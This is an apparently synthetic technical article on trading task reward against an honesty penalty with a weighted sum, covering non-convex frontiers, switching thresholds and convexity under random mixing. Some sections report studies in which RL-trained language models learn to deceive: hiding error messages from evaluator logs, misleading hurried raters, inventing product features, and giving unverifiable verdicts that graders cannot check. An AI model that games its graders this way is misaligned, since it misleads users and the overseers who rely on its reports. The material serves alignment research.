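# Linear scalarization and non-convex tradeoff frontiers between task reward and honesty

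## Task reward, honesty penalties and tradeoff frontiers

Linear scalarization combines several objectives into one number with a weighted sum. Developers of language models use it when they want a model to do well at a task and also be honest, and the two goals conflict. They score the task, subtract a penalty for deception, and train the model to maximize the result. According to multi-objective optimization theory, for some shapes of the tradeoff, the best policy under the weighted sum switches from mostly deceptive to mostly honest at a single value of the penalty, rather than gradually as the penalty increases, and no value selects a policy in between. Researchers dispute whether trained language models switch this abruptly and, if they do, whether the shape of the tradeoff is the cause.

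### Reinforcement learning of a language model

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model replies to many prompts, a grader gives each reply a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward replies more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

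A policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole reply as the action, so one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode. When a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, an episode has many steps. A policy's expected return is the total reward it earns per episode, averaged over prompts and the policy's own random sampling. Training pushes this average up, but the average doesn't show how the policy earned the reward.

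A deterministic policy always gives the same reply to the same input, while a stochastic policy samples its reply from a distribution. Language models are usually stochastic, but researchers often test them with greedy decoding, which makes them deterministic by taking the most likely token at every step.

Several of the experiments on honesty use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reply with the rest of the group. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. If the model has stopped writing honest replies to a prompt, the algorithm therefore has none to reinforce.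 Differences between versions of GRPO can matter for honesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and reports that including it moves the point at which its models turn from honesty to bluffing.

Many RL setups also penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and the reference, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. A larger β keeps the two models closer. Developers use this KL term to limit reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the grader. GRPO originally included a KL term, but some recent work omits it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points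 out. If the reference model is honest, the KL term penalizes lying even when the reward contains no honesty penalty.

### Why deception can pay

Deception earns reward when the grader cannot check what the model claims. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to graders who see the outcome of a task but not the reasoning, tool use and side effects behind it. The paper restates a theoretical result that if a policy looks best to such a grader but is actually worse than the best policy by some amount, the grader must overrate it, relative to the best policy, by at least that amount.

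*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which an agent works in a user's terminal while an evaluator reads the log. The agent can divert error messages so that they never appear in the log. If the evaluator thinks this is unlikely enough, they take a clean log to mean the task succeeded, and training on their judgements then favours hiding the errors.

Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. Training on human preferences made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the task. Their false positive rate, or how often they approved wrong answers, rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

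An automated grader can miss a false answer, just as a hurried person can. Bottman and Oblomkov ask a model whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the function fails, a test can confirm it. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct", because they cannot prove that a function has no bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore reward "correct" every time, even when the function is buggy. The honest answer on a buggy function earns a reward only if the model finds a working counterexample, so falsely answering "correct" is the safer choice.

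Sales tasks have the same structure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred and on the customers' comments. The fine-tuned model won about 56% of contests against the original model, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a 14% relative increase. Much higher rates appear without this kind of training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to act as merchants on a platform that cannot verify their listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product attributes in 63–80% of listings even when the prompt told them to be honest.

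RL may also tie honesty more closely to what a model thinks the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 models, after instilling opposite beliefs about the grader. The early checkpoint behaved much the same under either belief, but the late one broke its promises far less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty (9% of the time).

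### The penalty and its sign

The obvious remedy is to make deception cost something. Let R be task reward, the average score a policy earns with honesty left out of account. Let D be the deception rate, the average amount of deception per reply, from 0 (none) to 1 (wholly deceptive). Honesty is then 1 − D. The developer trains on

R − λD,

where the penalty weight λ is zero or positive. A larger λ punishes deception more, and λ = 0 recovers pure task reward. The penalty converts units: λ is the amount of task reward that a developer would give up to go from complete deception to complete honesty. Doubling every task score without doubling λ halves the penalty's effect, so values of λ from experiments with different reward scales are not comparable.

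Linear scalarization is appealing partly because it is convenient. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) show in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that a weighted sum of average rewards equals the average of the weighted sums. A developer can therefore subtract λ times the deception score from each reply's reward and train on the result with any ordinary RL algorithm. The survey instead uses positive weights that add up to 1. Weights of w on task reward and 1 − w on honesty rank policies the same way as the λ penalty when λ = (1 − w)/w.

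Li and colleagues use a reward of this type. A monitor model reads the full record of what an agent did and writes a critique, a verifier scores the critique, and the agent receives its task reward minus λ times that score. They prove that, with a perfect verifier and some further conditions, only honest policies are optimal when λ is large enough. The theorem concerns complete honesty and doesn't show how to obtain the partly honest policies, such as one that is 60% honest, that the dispute about jumps is over.

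*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a related reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The average reward is the share of correct answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones, which is R − λD with wrong answers in place of deception.

### Dominance, frontiers and convexity

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on one. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prompted two models to sell truthfully in a simulated house sale. Both earned a task reward of 0.45, but one scored 0.33 on deception and the other 0.75, so the first dominates the second.

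The achievable set contains every pair (D, R) that some allowed policy produces. Its Pareto frontier consists of the pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a policy Pareto optimal if its pair is on the frontier, and shows that the policies a weighted sum can find depend on whether stochastic policies are allowed.

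If D is on the horizontal axis and R is on the vertical one, better policies lie up and to the left. Where lying increases reward, the frontier rises from left to right. It may rise steeply and then flatten, because the first few lies bring most of the gain. The frontier then bows outward, toward the upper left, and a straight line between any two of its points runs below it or along it. Or it may start nearly flat and steepen, because the large gains come only with extensive lying. The frontier then bends inward, and a straight line between its ends passes above the points in the middle. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so the region on and under the frontier is convex in the first case but not in the second. The non-convex part of a frontier consists of the points that lie below a line joining two other achievable points.

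A made-up sales assistant shows the inward case. It has three ways of answering customers.

| Policy | What the assistant does | D | R | Height of the line from honest to deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Makes only true statements | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selective | Shades 40% of its statements | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Deceptive | Misleads throughout | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three policies are on the frontier, because each step up in reward comes with more deception. The straight line between the honest and deceptive policies gives a reward of 0.50 + 0.50 × D, which is 0.70 at D = 0.4. The selective policy earns only 0.62, which is 0.08 below the line, so no value of λ makes it the best choice. The first 0.4 of deception adds 0.12 to the reward, and the remaining 0.6 adds 0.38. A seller who wants a compromise between reward and honesty may still prefer the selective policy. Roijers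 and colleagues describe a mine owner in the same position, who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of each, and who wants the mixed site to keep different clients content.

Real measurements can have dents too. Of the eleven models that Abdulhai and colleagues compare on the house sale, four are undominated. One of these, trained with the RL algorithm REINFORCE, has D = 0.20 and R = 0.41, which is below the line joining its two neighbours (R is about 0.48 on that line at the same D). Another, fine-tuned on filtered dialogues, has D = 0.25 and R = 0.52, which lies above the line joining the two ends. But the four models come from different training methods rather than a sweep of λ, so the dent may reflect a weaker algorithm rather than a limit on what any policy could achieve.

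### What counts as honesty

D is an average, so very different behaviour can produce the same value. D is 0.4 for an assistant that shades 40% of the statements in every reply, and also for one that lies outright in 40% of its replies and is truthful in the rest. A measure that marks each reply only as deceptive or not gives light shading and an outright lie the same score.

Experiments also differ in what they count as dishonesty. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, count lies. A judge model, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, marks a reply as deceptive if the conversation's context directly contradicts it. Bottman and Oblomkov count unsupported verdicts. They measure honesty on code as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy under greedy decoding. A model that called every program buggy would score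 100%, so they separately report how the model treats correct programs. Greedy decoding also turns a slight preference for one verdict into a definite answer, so a small drift in probabilities can look like a large change in honesty.

Mohamadi and colleagues count the wrong answers a model gives when it could have abstained, and treat "I don't know" as the honest reply when the model is unsure. Bottman and Oblomkov also test abstention, on grade-school mathematics, but in their experiment "I don't know" is the reply that earns reward when there is no check, and the model's honesty score is the share of problems it answers. The same shift toward abstaining would therefore count as a gain in honesty for Mohamadi and colleagues and a loss for Bottman and Oblomkov.

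Different measures of deception can give different results on the same dialogues. Abdulhai and colleagues scored conversations in which a charity worker seeks a donation. A judge model labeled a 0.17 share of utterances deceptive. Their own measure, belief misalignment, which tracks how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, gave 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across four tasks, the five measures they compared had correlations with human ratings between 0.58 and 0.79, and belief misalignment had the highest. A result on one kind of honesty therefore may not hold for another. For example, a penalty that teaches a model to abstain when unsure may do nothing to stop it from concealing a defect it knows about.

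There are four competing explanations of how a trained model responds to a small change in λ. The first is that the optimum jumps from one side of an inward bend in the frontier to the other, because no policy inside the bend maximizes a weighted sum. Others argue that a model can choose at random between honest and deceptive behaviour, which fills in the bend. A third explanation is that the change is gradual, because the KL term and differences between prompts in how much reward lying earns may spread the switch over a range of penalties. The fourth is that the training process causes the jump, because an early lead for one kind of reply can grow until the model gives almost nothing else, whatever the shape of the frontier.

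## The view that a weighted sum cannot reach every good policy

The geometric explanation rests on a theorem that no value of λ makes a policy inside an inward bend of the frontier optimal under R − λD. A model trained close to the optimum should therefore jump across the bend as λ rises, however carefully the developer adjusts λ.

### The supporting-line argument

For a fixed λ, all the pairs (D, R) that earn the same score c satisfy R − λD = c, or R = c + λD. This is a straight line with slope λ that crosses the vertical axis at height c. A higher score gives a higher parallel line, so maximizing R − λD amounts to sliding the line upward until it is about to leave the achievable set. The last point it touches is the best policy, and every other achievable point lies on or below this line, which is called a supporting line.

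Now take a policy P that lies below the line segment joining two other achievable policies, A and B. For any slope, A and B are on or below the supporting line, so the whole segment between them is too. P is below that segment, so it is strictly below the supporting line and is not the best policy for that slope.

The algebra is just as short. Suppose P's deception rate is a weighted average of the other two, D_P = (1 − t)D_A + tD_B for some t between 0 and 1, while its reward falls short of the same average, R_P < (1 − t)R_A + tR_B. Subtracting λD_P from both sides gives

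R_P − λD_P < (1 − t)(R_A − λD_A) + t(R_B − λD_B).

The right-hand side is an average of A's and B's scores, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. At least one of A and B therefore outscores P for every λ, though which one does can depend on λ.

A weighted sum can thus select only policies on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every achievable pair. The proof doesn't depend on the training method, because a better optimizer or a longer run only brings the model closer to the maximum of R − λD, and P is not the maximum for any λ.

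### Where the sales assistant switches

The made-up sales assistant has an honest policy (D = 0, R = 0.50), a selective one (D = 0.4, R = 0.62) and a deceptive one (D = 1, R = 1.00). With a penalty of λ on D, the selective policy scores 0.62 − 0.4λ. It beats the honest policy (0.50) only if λ is below 0.30 and the deceptive policy (1 − λ) only if λ is above 0.633, so no λ makes it the best of the three.

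These two limits are the rewards gained per unit of added deception, 0.30 in going from the honest policy to the selective one and 0.633 in going from selective to deceptive. If λ is between them, the assistant can improve its score by switching from the selective policy to either of the others. Increasing returns like these bend the frontier inward. A seller who admits to a damp cellar may gain little from hiding a leaking roof, because the buyer has already lowered the offer.

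The honest and deceptive policies tie when 0.50 = 1 − λ, at λ = 0.5. This is the switching penalty λ*, and in general it is the slope of the line (the chord) that joins the two policies on either side of the bend:

λ* = (R_deceptive − R_honest) / (D_deceptive − D_honest).

The best policy has D = 1 below λ* and D = 0 above it. The table gives the scores at five penalties. Its last column shows a variant in which the selective policy earns 0.80 instead of 0.62.

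| λ | Honest | Deceptive | Selective (R = 0.62) | Selective (R = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

In the variant, the first 0.4 of deception adds 0.75 of reward per unit, and the rest adds 0.333 per unit. Because returns diminish, the frontier bows outward, and the selective policy has the highest weighted sum for every λ between 0.333 and 0.75.

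The boundary between reachable and unreachable policies is sharp. At λ = 0.5, the original selective policy scores 0.08 less than the other two, which is its distance below the line joining them. If it had earned 0.71 instead of 0.62, it would lie just above the line and have the highest weighted sum for λ between about 0.483 and 0.525. Someone who measures R with an error of 0.02 couldn't tell whether a policy earning about 0.70 is reachable.

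### Deception as a staircase

Raising λ can never raise the deception rate of the best policy. Let (D₁, R₁) be optimal at λ₁ and (D₂, R₂) be optimal at a larger penalty λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own penalty:

R₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁D₂

R₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂D₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, D₁ must be at least as large as D₂. The first inequality then implies that R₁ is at least as large as R₂, so neither deception nor task reward can rise when the penalty increases. If an experiment shows deception rising with the penalty by more than sampling noise, at least one of the two policies is not optimal for its penalty.

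With finitely many policies, the best policy's deception rate D can take only finitely many values, so a plot of D against λ is a descending staircase. Each drop occurs where λ equals the slope of the line joining two neighbouring policies on the hull, and its height is the difference between their deception rates. Where the frontier bends inward, the drop spans the whole bend and skips every policy inside it. In the sales example, there is a single drop from 1 to 0. If one bend takes up most of a frontier, the drop across it is the largest.

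A drop on its own doesn't show that the frontier bends inward. In the variant with diminishing returns, D falls from 1 to 0.4 at λ = 0.333 and from 0.4 to 0 at λ = 0.75 because the assistant has no other policies. To support the geometric explanation, a researcher must also identify an intermediate policy that the model could follow, that no other policy dominates, and that training on the weighted sum doesn't select.

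The drop does not show up in the total score. Roijers and colleagues note that the best achievable weighted score, as a function of the weight, is convex and made of straight segments. For the sales assistant it is 1 − λ up to λ = 0.5 and a constant 0.50 after that. The curve has a kink at 0.5 but no gap, even though task reward halves there and deception vanishes. A developer has to plot R and D separately to see these changes.

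### Why a finer search over λ does not help

A developer who gets a deceptive model at λ = 0.4 and an honest one at λ = 0.6 will naturally try 0.5, then perhaps 0.49 and 0.51. If the frontier bends inward, these runs only locate λ* more precisely, because no value of λ makes the selective policy optimal.

Choosing the weights adaptively runs into the same limit. *SURF*, a 2026 paper on spacing solutions evenly along a frontier, describes a standard method called Optimistic Linear Support, which picks each new weight based on the policies found so far. According to the paper, the method seeks the convex coverage set, a set that contains a best policy for every weight. For the sales assistant, such a search could stop after three runs. A run at λ = 0 yields the deceptive policy, a run at a very large λ yields the honest one, and their weighted scores are equal at λ = 0.5. A third run at λ =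 0.5 finds no policy that scores above 0.50, which proves that no other policy beats both of them at any weight. The search therefore ends without returning the selective policy.

Finer steps do help when the frontier bows outward but the developer has spaced the weights badly. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for why weighted sums reach all parts of a frontier only when it is convex, which engineers already knew. They also explained why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced solutions even on a convex frontier. Each weight selects the point where the frontier has a matching slope, and the slope may change faster in some places than in others.

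Suppose the frontier follows R = 0.5 + 0.5√D. Its slope is 0.25/√D, so the best policy under penalty λ has D = 0.0625/λ² once λ exceeds 0.25. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.50 cuts deception from 1 to 0.25, but raising it to 0.75 only cuts deception to 0.11. A developer who tried only λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.50 might report a sudden switch, even though λ = 0.30 gives D = 0.69 and λ = 0.35 gives D = 0.51. A coarse sweep can't distinguish a steep slope from a true gap, so a developer needs to test closely spaced penalties before claiming a jump.

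### From engineering to reinforcement learning

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) brought the argument into RL in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They argued that scalarization is fundamentally limited as a way to find the frontier, so systems should produce a set of policies that approximates all of it. They also published three test problems with known frontiers, so researchers can count the policies a method misses.

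A later example is small enough to check by hand. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) describes a spaceship that delivers a shipment and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a safe but slow indirect route, a quicker direct route with some risk of pirates, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails 15% of the time. Three choices on each leg make nine deterministic policies, of which five are undominated on the two objectives, the chance of success and the average time.

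Suppose the owner wants the shortest trip that has at least an 88% chance of success. The best of the nine policies is to fly out directly and return by the indirect route, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. No weighted sum selects it. Teleporting out and returning indirectly succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5 units, while taking the indirect route both ways always succeeds but takes 22. On the line between these two policies, a 90% chance of success corresponds to 13 units. The policy the owner wants is 1.5 units slower than that, so one of the other two always has a better weighted sum. As the weight on success rises, the selected policy switches directly from the one that succeeds 85% of the time to the one that always succeeds.

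### Experiments with a submarine

The best-known test of the theorem in RL is Deep Sea Treasure, one of the problems Vamplew's group devised. An agent steers a submarine through a grid containing ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are farther away. The two objectives are a valuable treasure and a short trip. The quickest route to each treasure is on the frontier, which bends inward along its whole length.

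Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this problem with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Their version kept separate estimates for treasure and time and combined them when choosing an action. They tried 11 weights on time, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment 50 times. With a weighted sum, the seven lowest weights all led agents to the farthest treasure, worth 124, and the four highest all led them to the nearest, worth 1. No weight led them to any of the eight treasures in between. After about 100 training episodes the results no longer varied between repetitions, so chance doesn't explain the missing policies.

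The chord formula also predicts where this switch occurs. Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the test in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), with the same discount factor of 0.9, which shrinks rewards by 10% per step of delay. After discounting, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes 1 unit of time, and the farthest is worth 18.61 and takes 8.64. The slope between them is 17.61/7.64, or about 2.30 units of treasure per unit of time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.697 on time. Van Moffaert and colleagues' agents switched treasures between weights of 0.6 and 0.7.

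Shah and Jeewa trained for 400,000 steps at each of 11 weights and averaged over ten trials. The weighted sum again ended with 2 of the 10 policies. Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, ended with 3, compared with 8 in the 2013 experiment. Pareto Q-learning found 9. It keeps a set of undominated outcomes for each action instead of using weights, and it learns many policies at once.

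Hypervolume, one of the standard quality measures, barely reflects this failure. It is the area between the policies found and a fixed poor outcome, so a larger value is better. The weighted sum scored 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97%, even though it found only the two extreme policies and missed all eight compromises between them. The two extremes account for nearly all of the area.

The same paper has a result that favours the weighted sum. In Four-Room, a larger problem, the agent collects three kinds of objects, each a separate objective. Shah and Jeewa trained on 64 combinations of weights for 800,000 steps each. The weighted sum found 12 policies and Chebyshev scalarization found 9, according to their table of results (their discussion gives 14 and 11). The weighted sum's hypervolume was 71.38, against 49 for Chebyshev. Pareto Q-learning was impractical on a problem of this size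 because it needs a table entry for every state and action. The true frontier of Four-Room is unknown, but it evidently has many policies that a weighted sum can reach. Deep Sea Treasure confirms what happens on a frontier that bends inward everywhere, but it doesn't show how often other problems have such frontiers.

### Weighted losses in neural networks

*Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) applies the argument to neural networks in general. Most networks train on a sum of losses, such as a prediction error plus a penalty on large parameters, and practitioners adjust the weight between them by trial and error. In a toy problem, this worked well for one model and failed for another. With the second model, every weight led to one of two clusters of solutions, each of which did little to reduce one of the losses. Both cases used the same losses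 and optimizer, but the models differed in the set of outcomes their parameters could produce.

For honesty training, this implies that the shape of the frontier depends on the model as well as the task. Two language models could be trained with the same reward and the same honesty penalty, and one's behavior might change smoothly as λ varies while the other's changes abruptly.

Degrave and Korshunova picture the total loss as a tilted plane above the two separate losses, with training as a pebble rolling down it. Changing the weight changes the tilt. When the frontier is convex, the pebble's resting point moves gradually as the plane tilts, but when it is concave, the pebble rolls into one of two corners. The compromise between the corners is a saddle point, where the pebble could balance in theory but any nudge would send it toward one of them.

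The frontier R = 0.5 + 0.5D², which has increasing returns throughout, gives a concrete example of the saddle. Its slope is D, so at λ = 0.4 the supporting-line condition of equal slopes holds at D = 0.4. The score there is 0.42, the lowest anywhere on the frontier, while complete honesty scores 0.50 and complete deception scores 0.60. An optimizer that moves along the frontier to increase its score ends at complete deception if it starts above D = 0.4 and at complete honesty if it starts below.

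The result therefore depends on the starting point as well as λ. Degrave and Korshunova observe that adjusting the weight changes how many starting points lead to each corner but doesn't make the points in between reachable. In the formula above, a model that begins with D = 0.3 becomes honest once λ exceeds 0.3, although the two ends don't score equally until λ = 0.5. So an inward bend can cause a jump at a penalty other than the λ* given by the chord formula. Degrave and Korshunova add that many real frontiers mix inward and outward stretches, so a small change in the weight can suddenly move the solution from one outward stretch to another.

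According to Degrave and Korshunova, practitioners rarely notice any of this because they plot the total loss and conclude that the result is merely sensitive to the weight. The frontier's shape is also hard to check. Mapping it is harder than the original training problem, and a proof of convexity would have to cover everything the network's parameters can produce. This is a practical weakness of the geometric explanation, because the theorem is certain but its premise is very hard to verify for a large model.

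### What a single reward can express

For a broad class of goals, developers cannot avoid this limit by designing a better reward instead of adding up two scores. Skalse and Abate prove this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023). They define a multi-objective goal as a rule that ranks all policies from worst to best using each policy's average return on each objective. If a single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, produces the same ranking as the rule, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. A developer therefore cannot use a Markovian reward to express a goal that no weighted sum can express.

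Intuitively, a policy's average return under any Markovian reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If policies with the same scores on every objective must rank equally, the return can depend on those frequencies only through the scores. Because the return is linear, it must then be a weighted sum of the scores. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to economist John Harsanyi's result that, under similar conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

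Several natural goals fail the test, except in trivial cases. These include ranking policies by their worst score, putting one objective strictly first and using the second only to break ties, and maximizing one objective once the other has reached a threshold. Many people would use the threshold goal to argue for a partly honest assistant, which should earn as much as possible with a deception rate of at most 0.4. For the three sales policies, that goal ranks selective first, honest second and deceptive last. No value of λ gives this ranking, because a weighted sum places selective above honest only if λ is below 0.30, and honest above deceptive only if λ is above 0.5.

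The theorem is about complete rankings of policies. Skalse and Abate note that some reward can always make a particular deterministic policy come out best, provided the policy depends only on the current state. A developer could reward the assistant for making exactly the statements that the selective policy makes. But the developer would need to know the desired behaviour in every situation in advance, and the reward would no longer be a combination of a task score and an honesty score. Skalse and Abate prefer to require a complete ranking because training in complex environments seldom finds the exact optimum, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

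### Whether a language model's frontier bends inward

Recent work on language models repeats the geometric result. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) derives it from the supporting hyperplane theorem, which extends the supporting line to any number of objectives, and uses it to argue for changing the weights during training. It also says that in online RL a model's scores are a highly non-linear function of its parameters. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about agents that use tools, where any fixed set of weights can miss undominated policies. Both papers cite earlier theory for the claim, so they apply it more widely but add no evidence that the frontiers of language models actually bend inward.

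This explanation depends entirely on the premise that the frontier bends inward. That is plausible where deception has increasing returns and where the model must commit to one kind of behaviour, as the submarine must commit to one treasure. It is much less certain if the model may choose at random. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the achievable set is convex for stationary policies, which may randomize their actions but follow the same rule at every step. A convex set has no inward bends, which are where a weighted sum misses policies.

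## The view that random choice between policies removes the non-convexity

Because language models sample their replies, the sales assistant can also choose at random between the three listed policies. For example, it can answer 60% of customers honestly and mislead the other 40% throughout. Its deception rate is then 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, the same as the selective policy's, but its reward is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.70 instead of 0.62. If it misleads only 24% of customers, it matches the selective policy's reward of 0.62 with a deception rate of 0.24. Any share strictly between 24% and 40% beats the selective policy on both objectives. When random choice is allowed, the selective policy is therefore no longer on the frontier, which becomes the straight line R = 0.5 + 0.5D.

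Supporters of the second explanation argue that random choice fills in every inward bend, so a weighted sum misses no Pareto-optimal policy. By the same reasoning, a submarine that heads for the nearest treasure on some trips and the farthest on the others does better, on average, than one that always heads for the same treasure in between. The eight policies that the weighted sum missed are Pareto optimal only among policies that always take the same route.

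### Why averages mix along straight lines

For single replies the proof is short. Let μ(x) be the probability of prompt x and π(y|x) the probability that the policy answers it with reply y. Let r(x, y) and d(x, y) be the reply's task score and deception score. Then

R = Σ μ(x) π(y|x) r(x, y) and D = Σ μ(x) π(y|x) d(x, y),

where the sums run over all prompts and replies. Both are linear in the probabilities π(y|x). If a new policy averages the probabilities of two others with weights 1 − t and t, its D and R are the same average of theirs. As t goes from 0 to 1, the pair (D, R) moves along the straight line between the two policies, so the achievable set is convex.

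Mixing policies needs more care in longer episodes, because an action affects which situations come later. Suppose a sale takes two messages. One policy tells the truth in both messages and another lies in both, whatever came before. An assistant that averages the two policies' probabilities at each message lies exactly once in half of its conversations. If buyers notice contradictions, it may earn less than either original policy.

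The way around this is to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which theorists call its occupancy measure. Let θₕ(s, a) be the probability that the policy is in state s at step h and takes action a. The expected task reward is the sum of θₕ(s, a) × rₕ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, and total deception has the same form. Both are therefore linear in θ. (Dividing total deception by the number of replies gives D, if every episode has the same number.)

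Qiu and colleagues write down the conditions that these frequencies must meet. None is negative, those at each step add up to 1, and the episode begins in the starting state. The frequency with which a policy arrives in a state must also equal the frequency with which it acts there:

Σ θₕ(s, a) P(s′|s, a) = Σ θₕ₊₁(s′, a′),

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The left side sums over s and a, and the right side over a′. All the conditions are linear, so the permitted frequencies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Every point of the polytope also belongs to a real policy, which takes action a in state s with probability θₕ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. Since D and R are linear in θ, the achievable pairs form a polytope too, which with two objectives is a polygon.

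In the two-message sale, averaging the frequencies gives a policy equivalent to picking one of the two original policies at random at the start and keeping it. After a first lie, only the lying policy's visits count, so the new policy lies again, and by the same reasoning it stays truthful after a true first message. A language model needs no hidden memory to do this, because its input includes the conversation so far.

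### The convexity theorems

Earlier work had shown that the achievable set is convex if an agent may pick a deterministic policy at random before each episode. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved that the set is also convex for single stationary policies, assuming finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. Under the same assumptions, they proved that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum for some choice of weights. Many researchers had believed for over a decade that the achievable set is not convex and that weighted sums are therefore too weak. Lu and colleagues point out that their result also follows from Kallenberg's 1983 work on occupancy measures.

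Their own proof uses small adjustments to a policy. Changing the action probabilities in one state moves the policy's returns along a straight line, though not at a constant rate. Combining changes in several states can move the returns in any direction, unless the policy is already optimal for some weighting. Every point on the line between any two policies' returns is therefore achievable.

Qiu and colleagues prove two propositions for episodes of fixed length. The first (Proposition 4.1) is that the set achievable by stochastic policies is a convex polytope. The second (Proposition 4.2) is that a stochastic policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives for some strictly positive weights. If a weight may be zero, the maximizers also include weakly Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy beats on every objective. With a penalty on deception,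 both weights are positive whenever λ is above zero.

For deterministic policies, only half of Proposition 4.2 holds. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights still gives a Pareto-optimal policy, but it may miss others. The counterexample has four actions, which score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3) on two objectives. No other action dominates the fourth, but it is below the line joining the first two, so no weights select it. Random choice removes the problem because an agent that takes the second action 70% of the time and the first 30% of the time averages (0.65, 0.35), which dominates the fourth action.

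*Panacea* (2024), which describes a method for adapting one model to many preferences, applies the argument to language models. Its proof assumes that a model can represent any mixture of the policies involved, because an average of token distributions is itself a token distribution. But averaging with fixed weights at every token does not mix whole replies. If an honest policy writes "some damp" and a deceptive one writes "no defects", the token-by-token average can produce "no damp". To reproduce the mixture, the model must continue each reply the way it began. A large model can probably learn to do this, in which case the frontier of its average scores has no inward bend and the premise of the geometric explanation is false.

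### Why the jump survives

Removing the bend doesn't remove the jump. On the line R = 0.5 + 0.5D, the weighted sum is

R − λD = 0.5 + (0.5 − λ)D.

The score rises with D when λ is below 0.5 and falls with D when λ is above it, so the best policy still switches from wholly deceptive to wholly honest at the same penalty as before. When λ is exactly 0.5, every mixture scores 0.50.

The policy that misleads 40% of customers never has the highest score on its own. At λ = 0.49 it scores 0.504, below the deceptive policy's 0.510, and at λ = 0.51 it scores 0.496, below the honest policy's 0.500. It is "optimal for some weight" only because it ties for the highest score with infinitely many other policies at one value of λ.

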